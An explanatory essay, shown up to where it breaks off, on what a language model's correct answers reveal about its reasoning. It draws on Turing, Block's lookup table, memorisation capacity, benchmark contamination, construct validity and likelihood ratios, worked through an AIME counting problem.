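# What an AI model's outputs show about its reasoning, and what must be known of its training and use

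## Why a convincing answer does not explain itself

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. People use these models to answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Since 2024, companies have also offered reasoning models, which produce long stretches of working before they answer. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, reports that researchers on both sides of the debate accept that the models get such results but disagree about what the models do to produce them.

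A teacher gives a model a competition problem in number theory and gets back a correct, clearly written solution. The model may have derived it through steps that depend on the details of the problem. It may also have reproduced a forum solution to a nearly identical problem in its training text, with the numbers changed. Or a search tool may have fetched the solution, a short program may have tried every case, or a colleague may have fixed the draft before the teacher saw it. The solution could be worded identically in every case. How it was produced may not matter to a teacher who only wants a solution and can check it, but it does matter to one who wants to know whether the model will solve next week's problem, which hasn't appeared on any forum.

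### How a current model is made and used

Developers split a corpus, a very large collection of text, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a passage from the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to give a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

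Training adjusts a model towards the right output, but does not favour working that output out over storing it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use the example of a training text that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A model can improve its predictions on that text either by storing the digits or by acquiring a general way of doing the arithmetic.

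A base model is trained to continue text rather than answer questions, so developers train it further to follow instructions, answer correctly or behave in a chosen way. This stage is called post-training, and it can include reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check tests each final answer, such as whether a number matches or code runs, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. If the check covers only the final answer, a lucky guess or a remembered result gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

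In 2022, researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt included examples of worked reasoning or just asked them to think step by step. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first model trained to write out its reasoning without being asked. Each piece of this written reasoning goes back into the model as input and can affect what comes next. OpenAI's published description of GPT-5.6 says that reinforcement learning teaches its models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. This is OpenAI's interpretation of the training, and it leaves open whether the written reasoning reflects the process behind the answer. Newer models are trained in broadly the same way. OpenAI credits the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) to changes throughout training, from the pre-training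 data to the grading during reinforcement learning.

People rarely use a model on its own. They write prompts, connect it to search engines and calculators, run it many times and keep the best attempt, or pass its drafts through a checking program. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page on its current model, describes engineering work that runs for days while the model coordinates hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. When a system like this produces a correct answer, part of the reason may be that a checking program rejected the bad drafts.

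### Turing's test and Block's table

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game that judges a machine by its answers alone. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

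Turing had a good argument for judging a machine by its answers alone. We have no direct access to other people's thinking either, and if we required it, each of us would have to doubt that anyone else thinks. But he expected more than one good answer. He pointed out that examiners use oral examinations to discover whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion", and he imagined a machine being questioned in this way about its own sonnet. Asked why it chose "a summer's day" over "a spring day", the machine replies that "a spring day" would not scan. A recording of somebody reading a sonnet could not answer a series of such questions.

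A recording that covered every possible follow-up would be the machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981 in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin A, B, C, and so on until the hour ends. It has a sensible reply to anything, including the questions about the sonnet, but Block reckons it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun and put it on the list.

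Nobody could build Block's machine. Block calculates that, with 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences to the hour, the list for an hour's conversation would need 10^1500 entries, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever one is asked, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. One could amend the definition by adding that the system must avoid an explosive search through possibilities, a reply that Block credits to Daniel Dennett. Block says this concedes his point, because the added condition concerns what goes on inside the system. Hanoch Ben-Yami objected in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour and not in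 its internal process. But Block stipulates that the replies are sensible whatever the interrogator types, so the objection needs more than a claim that we would recognise the lack of intelligence when we saw it.

Block's case shows that a system can behave as if it were intelligent without being intelligent. It does not show that any real system works from such a table, and his figure of 10^1500 makes it almost certain that none does. An hour of sensible conversation can still be strong evidence of intelligence if the other ways of producing it are improbable enough. Block also allows that an intelligent system could work differently from people, and gives the example of Martians who are as intelligent as we are but have quite different mental machinery. He rules out one sort of process, very simple operations on a vast store, and admits that he cannot say much about the richer sort that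 intelligence requires.

A lesser example of his may be more useful for today's systems. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. This requires only a connection that the spectators don't know about, not an astronomically large table. A model with a search tool or a human helper has connections of that kind.

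### How much a model can store

Could a model be a smaller version of the table, with the answers to everything people are likely to ask? Its size is against it. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, whose developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes. The corpus is more than two hundred times larger than the file. (Seven terabytes comes to half a byte per token, less than ordinary text takes up, so the real gap is probably wider.)

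A file's size is only an upper limit on what it holds, and Morris and colleagues wanted the actual figure. They count a text as memorised to the extent that having the trained model makes the text cheaper to encode than a reference model alone would. In symbols, the memorisation of a text x is

H(x | R) − H(x | R, T),

where R is a reference model that captures the general regularities of the data, T is the trained model, and H is the length in bits of the shortest encoding. If R can already do arithmetic, the digits of 2 to the power of 100 cost little to encode, and T gets little credit for having memorised them. To measure the total capacity, the researchers trained small models on random strings, which have no regularities to learn, and increased the amount of data until the models stored no more. The ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

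The figure varies with the model and the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sums up earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for its own family of models. The larger estimates come partly from models far smaller than those in commercial use, so applying them to an 8-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation. This uncertainty hardly matters here, because at 3.6 bits per parameter that model could hold only 3.6 gigabytes, about one part in two thousand of its corpus.

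Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise it until their capacity fills, and then start to replace stored particulars with reusable patterns. This is evidence that a model does more than store its training text. It does not show that a model derives its answers, since "problems worded like this one usually come out at 2" is also a reusable pattern.

The size argument applies to the whole corpus and shows very little about any one page. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested passages from 200 books on 14 models, giving each model 50 tokens from a book and calculating the probability it assigned to the exact next 50. The models showed little sign of having memorised many of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, appeared to have memorised most of several books, and a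 few of them entirely.

A written solution to a competition problem might take up two kilobytes. On the 3.6-bit estimate, even the 8-billion-parameter model could store more than a million of them if it stored nothing else. The teacher at the start therefore cannot rule out recall by arguing that the model is too small to store the solution. If the model has a search tool, it does not need to store the solution at all. Block anticipated something like this mixture when he suggested that a machine that only had to do as well as most people might get by on a modest stock of stored conversations and a bag of tricks.

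Conversely, as Morris and colleagues point out, a model's output can match a passage in its training data without proving that the model stored the passage. For example, a model can correctly answer an addition problem that was not in its training data.

### Why the same answer means more from a person

When a student hands in a convincing solution in an exam, the teacher readily concludes that the student worked it out. This conclusion is usually right, but it also depends on what the teacher knows about students and the exam. The teacher knows roughly how people learn mathematics, how many problems a student can get through in a year, and how badly most people remember long arguments they haven't understood. The teacher also knows that the exam was supervised and that students had no phones. If some of these conditions didn't hold, for example because the student had seen the paper beforehand,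 the same solution would be much weaker evidence that the student worked it out.

With a model, somebody has to establish the equivalent facts, and the developer may not have published them. OpenAI's August 2026 document on GPT-5.6 describes the training data as "diverse datasets" that include publicly available information from the internet and material from partners. A teacher could not tell from that description whether a particular problem was in the data. Fuller disclosure is possible, since *Olmo 3* (2025) released every stage of the training and every item of data for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

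In *The Mimicry Trap*, Giorgio Gilestro suspects that sceptics apply a double standard when they discount a language model's performance because of its training data but don't discount a person's because of their education. He draws a comparison with crows, since scientists attributed their tool-making to instinct or conditioning for decades, and he asks sceptics to name in advance a result that would change their minds. The demand is fair, and a sceptic who cannot meet it is not really discussing evidence. But the teacher's worry that a student has already seen the answer is still reasonable, because it applies to people as well as models. It is different from objecting that the student was taught number theory, and Gilestro himself allows that a specific complaint about having seen the answer can be valid.

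Another reason for care is that people can read reasoning into an answer. Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program that held typed conversations by finding keywords and rearranging the user's sentences. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could find "you" and "me", keep the words between them and reply with a question about why the user thought so. This required no understanding of hatred. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a shrewd choice because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. Users assumed the question had a purpose, and so supplied the knowledge and reasoning themselves.

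Weizenbaum reported that some people who used ELIZA were very hard to convince that the program was not human. Block repeats a story that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. People now call this readiness to find a mind behind fluent text the ELIZA effect, and it persists. "We react to language in a way that is very anthropomorphizing," the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine.

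ELIZA is a poor guide to how current models work. Weizenbaum wrote that the proper test of understanding is whether the subject can draw valid conclusions from what it is told. His program could not do that, but current models routinely do. Readers can still easily make the same mistake as ELIZA's users, and it is easier to make when the text is a page of correct mathematics.

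## Stating what is claimed, and about which system

A page of correct mathematics can suggest several conclusions, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reprints a problem, with a solution, from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. Somebody pairs off the letters A to L at random, writes each pair in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and lists the six words alphabetically. Contestants must find the probability that the last word contains G, write it as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and submit m + n.

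There are 10,395 ways to pair the letters. The last word is the one with the latest first letter. If G comes first in it, G's partner is one of the five letters after G, and the other four of those letters must all have partners between A and F, which gives 1,800 pairings. If G comes second, the word has to be FG, which gives 120. That makes 1,920 out of 10,395, or 128/693, so the answer is 821.

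### Five claims about one answer

Suppose a model prints this solution. The most modest claim is that 821 is right. A short program can verify this by checking all 10,395 pairings and counting those whose last word contains G. The claim would still be true if the model had guessed.

A reliability claim is that the system will be right on a stated class of cases. The class might be this problem with any letter in place of G, all AIME problems, or any counting problem a teacher is likely to set. One right answer is little evidence of reliability on any of these classes. For example, changing G to H changes the answer to 893, and a model that had merely stored 821 would get it wrong. The evidence has to be a success rate on cases drawn from the class, under the conditions in which people will use the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that performance depends heavily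 on the particular test examples and prompt, and that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, often fail to predict real-world performance.

The process claim is that the model derived 821 through steps that depend on the problem, rather than recalling it or guessing it from surface cues. Success on variants supports this claim but does not establish it, because a system that had stored the answers for all twelve letters would be perfectly reliable on that class without deriving anything. We therefore also need to know whether the problem and its variants were in the training data. The process claim can be true even when the answer is wrong. A model might count the pairings correctly and then make a mistake in the last addition, which is a failure of performance but not necessarily of competence.

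A separate claim, about faithfulness, is that the model used the steps it wrote. Valid steps don't confirm this, since a model could recall 821 and then write a sound justification for it. One test is to change the 1,800 in the working to 1,700 and let the model continue from there. If it relies on that number, it should finish with 349. If it still prints 821, it may have got the answer from somewhere else or noticed the mistake and corrected it, so the tester has to read what it wrote between the changed number and the answer.

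Lastly, someone may claim that the model reasons as people do. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, hold that when models stand in for human respondents in surveys and psychological tests, human-looking output and high accuracy are not enough to make the two comparable. The processes that generate the responses must also be similar, and so must the relations between the resulting scores. For the letters problem, one would want to know whether the model struggles with the same variants as students and makes the same mistakes. The number 821 is almost no evidence of either. Block's Martians could derive the answer but would fail this test because their mental machinery is different.

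### What counts as reasoning

The process claim depends on what counts as a derivation, and published definitions of reasoning differ enough that the same model could count as reasoning under one but not another. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says reasoning is usually understood as an ability to transform given information in structured ways to reach conclusions, solve multi-step problems or generalise, and that researchers often judge this from a model's behaviour. Another survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), starts from drawing conclusions and making decisions using available knowledge, and includes intuitive judgements driven by heuristics as "informal reasoning". On that definition, a model that guesses from surface cues may be reasoning informally. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't separate deriving an answer from guessing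 it, which is the distinction the process claim is about.

Nwadike and colleagues want something stricter. They define reasoning as a search for a connection between the concepts in the question and those in the answer, by way of intermediate ones. In their notation, a system takes an input x and passes through the states

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁),

choosing each step f in the light of the state before it. It stops at the first state that satisfies H(x, sₖ) = 1, where H is a test of whether it has reached the goal. Taking many steps is not enough. The next step and the stopping point must both depend on what the system has found so far.

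They contrast this with two other ways of getting an answer right. Memorisation means reproducing a stored sequence of tokens almost exactly, and it tends to fail when the wording changes. "Comprehension", in their rather unusual sense, means answering from learned associations, and it still works when the question is paraphrased. Their example is a multiple-choice question about where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were. A model can pick "populated areas" from the options just by associating the two phrases. Contamination can turn a test of reasoning into a test of something weaker. A model that has seen three school maths questions may have to search for the answer to a fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may answer the next almost automatically.

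This definition is narrower than the process claim. A student who has drilled the two-case method can work out the answer for G, and then for H, by a fixed routine. The student derives the answer through steps that depend on the problem, but does hardly any searching. The search definition is probably the right one for testing whether a model can find a method for an unfamiliar problem, but it is too strict if the aim is only to rule out recall and guessing.

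#### The argument about single forward passes

Nwadike and colleagues think evaluators should look for search in written reasoning, and they give a mathematical argument. A model produces each new token in a single run called a forward pass. The text goes through a fixed number of layers, which allows only a fixed number of sequential operations, however hard the question is. Merrill and Sabharwal proved, under an assumption about numerical precision, that this puts transformers (the standard design for language models) in a class of shallow circuits called TC⁰. Researchers do not expect such circuits to handle computations whose depth must grow with the length of the input, as it does in general search. A model can overcome this limit by writing, because each new token is fed back in as input. In an idealised setting, a transformer that writes t(n) tokens for an input of length n can simulate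 any computation that takes a Turing machine t(n) steps.

The limit applies as inputs get longer. It does not determine what a deep network can do in one pass on a problem of fixed size, and a problem with twelve letters might well be small enough to solve that way. The argument also does not show that the written words describe the search. Very long computations must go through the tokens, but the model may use those tokens to carry information other than what a reader takes them to mean.

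Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning can be internal, noting that Stephen Hawking reasoned just as well when he could not speak. Much of their case is that outsiders usually cannot inspect a commercial model's internals. That is a good practical reason to collect written reasoning, but it does not make the writing the same thing as the reasoning. They also object that models which loop internally can only loop a limited number of times. This is true, but written reasoning has an output limit too, although it is much higher.

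Under their definition, a score based on final answers is the weakest kind of test evidence. Publishing the working adds little until somebody checks it. They propose measuring both the average share of valid steps in a solution and the share of solutions in which every step is valid. A ten-step solution with one false step scores 0.9 on the first measure and 0 on the second. They also propose interventions like the one with 1,700, and a stopping test in which the evaluator caps the number of steps at several levels and records the accuracy at each. A system that searches should finish easy problems early and need the higher caps only for hard ones.

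#### Whether the word fits at all

Højer (2025) argues in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that the usual definitions of reasoning do not fit how language models work. Most of them describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically, and Højer sees nothing in a model's design or training that enforces logic. Højer describes a model as a Markov kernel, a rule κ that maps the text in the model's window, x, to next-token probabilities, κ(· | x). Training fits this rule to the regularities of a corpus. Where the corpus contains sound arguments, the output will often resemble sound argument, but nothing guarantees that it will be consistent. Højer would rather call this process inference, in the statistical sense.

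Two measurements follow from this view. If y follows from x by a logical rule, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. And if t rewrites a problem without changing its logic, the distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) should be less than a small number ε. In the letters problem, for example, one could replace A to L with the numbers 1 to 12 and ask about 7, and the answer should still be 821. But this distance compares probabilities for the next token, and a model could begin one reply with "Let" and the other with "There" without any difference in logic. Comparing the final answers over many runs would be better.

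Højer adds that good results on these measures would only illustrate how stable the kernel is, so on this view a model could pass every such test and still not reason. The Markov description is too general to support that conclusion, because any computer with a finite memory moves from state to state by such a rule, even one running a proof checker. The point about training is stronger, but it applies best to a base model. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards correct answers rather than resemblance to a corpus, although it does not enforce consistency either. Højer cites the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman for the principle that a rational decision should not depend on irrelevant changes in presentation, but they are famous for showing that such changes do affect people's decisions.

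### Which system the claim is about

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that language models produce plausible explanations but, unless augmented by other systems, do not test them against reality. They think this exception confirms their point, and it does if the claim is about the model alone. But a mathematician who connects a model to a proof checker has a system that does test its candidate proofs, and may be making a claim about that system.

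In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) urges people to distinguish the bare model from the system around it. Shanahan imagines a question-answering program called BOT that tells a user which country lies south of Rwanda. The model inside BOT only continues text, so to get an answer, the system adds an opening, hidden from the user, that presents the text as a conversation with a clever and knowledgeable AI agent. Shanahan considers it a category mistake to say that the bare model believes Burundi is south of Rwanda. The claim at least makes sense when made about the whole system, though Shanahan thinks it is false of a system as simple as BOT. Even a reader who disagrees with Shanahan about belief can accept that a claim about the model is different from a claim about the whole system.

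The same 821 could come from any of the following.

| Thing judged | What it includes | What may explain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Parameters after training on next-token prediction, and a prompt | A familiar text that continues this way |
| Post-trained model | The same network after further training | A method that training made more probable |
| Agent with tools | A model with search, code or repeated attempts | A program that counts all 10,395 pairings |
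| Person and AI together | The model's drafts and the person's choices | The person's suggestion to split the count into two cases |
| Product | Everything a company runs under one name, including hidden instructions | Any of these, and perhaps a different mixture after an update |

An agent that writes the counting program deserves credit for turning the problem into code, but this does not show that the model inside it could have found the two-case argument. When a person and a model work together, either can get credit for the other's work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about tests of people who may use AI, treats copying the AI's answer as a powerful source of "construct-irrelevant easiness". This is the psychologist Samuel Messick's term for anything that makes a test easier without the skill being tested. A person who repairs a model's drafts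 without saying so makes the model's test easier in the same way.

Evidence about one of these systems does not automatically apply to another. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) proposes that evaluators state the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period for every result. He imagines one study in which a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and a second in which lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. Both results can be true while 20 per cent of the finished memos are defective because the tool overlooks a controlling case and nobody checks for omissions.

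Sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations, meaning invented content, because they drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues, whom Reynolds cites, then found hallucinations on more than 17 per cent of queries for two of the leading products. A law firm can test a tool directly by sampling its own requests and checking the finished memos. If the results are good enough, the firm has grounds for using the tool on that kind of request without settling whether the model reasons. People who care only about results can often do without a claim about how the model works, but they need evidence about the system they will actually use, and a new version may call for new evidence.

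### What a test has to measure

A claim about reasoning that rests on a test score needs evidence that the score measures reasoning. Psychologists call this issue construct validity. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote that the issue arises whenever people interpret a test as a measure of "some attribute or quality which is not 'operationally defined'". It therefore arises when people interpret a model's score on a set of AIME problems as a measure of reasoning.

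*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) sets out the steps between an idea and a measurement. Researchers start with a background concept, here the vague everyday notion of reasoning. They then choose a systematised concept, such as the search definition, build an instrument to fit it, and collect scores. The test can miss part of the concept, for example if every problem is about counting. It can also measure something else as well, for example if scores depend on following a strict answer format or on having seen the questions before.

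In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well language model benchmarks deal with this. They began with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a small language model cut that to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those articles, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

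Reasoning was the subject of 18.5 per cent of the benchmarks. Of all 445 articles, 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. In 81.3 per cent, the score was based at least partly on exact matching against a reference answer, so a correct answer reached by luck would typically have counted in full.

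These figures describe what the articles reported. A benchmark may be valid even if its makers never argued that it was, and an argument for validity may be poor. The judgements were fairly hard to make. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, as well as everything since 2024.

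Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define the phenomenon, including what does not count. "Repeating memorised answers is not reasoning" is one of their examples.
- Measure that phenomenon and control for other skills, such as following a required format.
- Choose test items that represent the whole range of the task.
- Acknowledge the limitations of any reused data.
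- Prepare for contamination, for instance by keeping some items secret.
- Use statistics when comparing models.
- Analyse the errors, to see whether failures come from the phenomenon or from something else.
- Justify the claim that the test measures what it should.

They mention the AIME when discussing whether test items are representative. Contestants may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and success on such problems would not predict success with larger numbers. They also examine GSM8K, a well-known set of primary-school word problems, and find it generally valid as a measure of performance on problems of that kind, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more doubtful of the claim that the same scores are evidence of logical reasoning.

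### The dispute over validity

In 2026, philosophers and measurement researchers still disagreed about what makes such an interpretation valid. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends Cronbach and Meehl's answer. On their account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations to tasks and other constructs. For instance, an established theory of human abilities treats reasoning as related to working memory. A researcher would first specify the network, then build a test for each narrow task in it, such as continuing a number sequence. The researcher would then check that scores correlate where the theory predicts a relation and not where it doesn't, as between reasoning and emotional intelligence. If the scores don't fit the theory, either the tests or the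 theory may be wrong, and for language models Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

Messick proposed the rival account, and Michael Kane later refined it. On this account, validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of the scores, and one establishes it by supporting every link in an argument. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* summarises Kane's links as running from a performance to a score, from the score to similar tasks, from those tasks to the real domain, and from there to a decision. Freiesleben objects that this gives little help in saying what reasoning is, and notes that Kane thought theoretical constructs typically need a network. Reynolds replies that he is not using Kane's method to define reasoning, and that even a well-supported network would not show that a result still holds when a developer adds a search tool to the model or a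 lawyer reviews the output.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound. A claim that a model is reliable needs Kane's chain but often doesn't need a theory of reasoning. A general claim that a model is good at reasoning needs some account of what reasoning is and what else should accompany it, which a network can provide.

Networks face a practical difficulty, though, because language models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks of a public leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, which makes it hard to show that a test of reasoning measures something distinct. Zhu also tested whether the four benchmarks of economically useful work formed a separate group. They did not under a rule fixed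 in advance, but a statistical model with several factors predicted their scores slightly better than a single general index did, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "capabilities" that standard factor models extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size.

The pattern may not be stable either. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which a single component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation between models in 2023–2024, but only 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived. A network that fitted the earlier models might not fit the later ones.

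These correlations compare models with one another, so they can show that models which do well on one test tend to do well on a second, but not how any one model arrived at 821. A third account of validity, from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, bears more directly on that, because it requires that the attribute exists and that differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this requirement is too strict for language models, because researchers studying their internal workings have mostly explained narrow behaviours, such as addition, and not anything as broad as reasoning. That is a fair objection to applying it to every benchmark. But the process claim is about what caused an answer, so anyone who makes it needs some causal evidence, whether from changing the problem, changing the written steps or looking inside the model.

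## How much an output should count

Anyone judging the process claim will usually have an output long before they have causal evidence. The output is some evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the model was to produce the same output without reasoning, which depends on the model's training and setting.

### The likelihood ratio

Let E be the output, such as a correct solution to the letters problem. Let R be the claim that the model can derive answers to problems of this kind, and let K be whatever is known about its training and setting. The likelihood ratio is

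P(E | R, K) / P(E | not-R, K).

The numerator is the probability of the output if the claim R is true, and the denominator is its probability if R is false. If the ratio is 1, the output is no evidence either way. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on R after seeing the output are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio.

Suppose that a model that can reason solves a certain problem with probability 0.9. A model that can't reason solves it with probability 0.95 if a near-duplicate was in its training data, because it remembers the answer, and otherwise with probability 0.05, by luck. For an old and popular problem, the chance of a near-duplicate might be 0.8. A model that can't reason would then succeed with probability

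0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77,

and the ratio is 0.9/0.77, or about 1.2. A teacher who gave R even odds should now give it 54 per cent. If somebody wrote the problem last week and kept it private, the chance of a near-duplicate might be 0.01. A model that can't reason would then succeed with probability 0.059, the ratio is about 15, and even odds become 94 per cent. The two solutions could be equally well written.

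| Chance of a near-duplicate | Ratio for a right answer | Even odds become | Ratio for a wrong answer | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15 | 94% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 80% | 0.13 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 54% | 0.43 | 30% |

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) uses the same theorem to help estimate the probability that a model is contaminated. Its method gives only an upper limit on the ratio, and so on the probability. A high limit does not settle whether the model is contaminated, though a low one is reassuring.

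When a duplicate is likely, a wrong answer lowers the teacher's forecast much more than a right one raises it, because the teacher already expected a right answer with a probability of about 0.84. This doesn't bias the forecast against the model. The likely small rise and the unlikely large fall balance out, so the teacher's average forecast of the later figure is still 50 per cent.

A model's failures need to be interpreted as carefully as its successes. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor reasonably wonders whether the student has memorised reused questions. But a failure can also have a cause unrelated to the ability being tested. Language models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry", and Grzankowski and colleagues point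 out that a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. A model that reasons well could easily fail such a question, so the failure is weak evidence that it can't reason.

R is a claim about what the model can do. Even if R is true, the model may not have reasoned on this occasion. When a duplicate is likely, a teacher who is sure that the model can reason still can't be sure that it derived this solution.

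How a model is used affects the ratio in the same way as its training data does. If someone runs a model 100 times and keeps a correct answer if there is one, a model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt will produce at least one correct answer 99.4 per cent of the time, provided the attempts are independent. A correct answer selected this way is therefore almost no evidence of reasoning.

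### A hundred answers from one source

One could try to remove the doubt by setting a hundred problems instead of one. On the figures above, a model that can reason would almost certainly get at least 80 right. If each problem had an independent 0.01 chance of having a near-duplicate in the training data, a model that can't reason would almost never score that high, and the ratio for a score of 80 or more would be about 10^78.

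But suppose that all hundred problems come from the same web page, which has a 0.01 chance of being in the training data. A model that can't reason will almost certainly pass if it was trained on that page, so its chance of passing is about 0.01 and the ratio is about 100. That is still strong evidence, but another thousand problems from the same page would not strengthen it. If the page instead has a 0.8 chance of being in the training data, the ratio is only about 1.25. Passing then raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 55.5 per cent, compared with 54 per cent after a single right answer. In general, if a leak would be enough to pass the test, the ratio for passing cannot exceed 1 divided by the chance that the whole set leaked.

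*BeyondBench* (2025) calculates how likely test problems are to have leaked into training data if each leaks independently. With 10,000 test problems and 10^11 training examples, all drawn from 10^12 possible problems, at least one test problem is practically certain to have leaked. But each has only about a 10 per cent chance of having leaked, so it is practically impossible that all of them did. The calculation is correct given its assumptions, but real problems leak in groups, because competitions publish whole question papers and benchmark makers often release all their questions in one file.

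For similar reasons, it matters which problems a model solved. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones and fewer people circulate them. If so, when a benchmark has partly leaked, its hard items provide most of the remaining evidence about a model's reasoning. This is plausible for questions that experts write privately, but less so for the AIME, whose hardest problems are as public as its easiest.

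A leak may also help less than the 0.95 used in the example. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. One was trained on about 15,000 clean examples, the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. The clean version averaged 42.47 per cent on those benchmarks, and the contaminated one averaged 53.27 per cent. On the 2025 AIME, the clean version scored 21.67 per cent and the contaminated one 40 per cent, but on AMC23, another competition set, both scored 77.5 per cent.

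A single cause raised scores on several benchmarks, but a model that had been shown the AIME problems three times still got most of them wrong. If a near-duplicate gave a model that can't reason only a 0.4 chance of solving the popular problem, the ratio for a right answer would be 2.7 instead of 1.2. Larger models probably memorize more, and a chance of 0.95 may be about right for some of them. Before attributing a score to contamination, evaluators should check whether there was enough contamination to produce it.

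### The mimicry argument

Some sceptics discount a model's outputs for a more general reason, which does not depend on any particular leak. Developers train models to produce text like ours, so we should expect the text to look like the work of something with a mind. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) make this argument precise in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. Their argument is about consciousness, but much of it applies to other capacities.

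The argument starts with an example from biology. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and predators have learned to avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern because it puts off the same predators. The monarch's pattern (S1) indicates a further feature (F), toxicity. The viceroy's pattern (S2) exists because a receiver, the predator, treats S1 as a sign of F. This explanation holds whether or not the viceroy is toxic, so one can't infer toxicity from its wings, though it might still be toxic to some predators.

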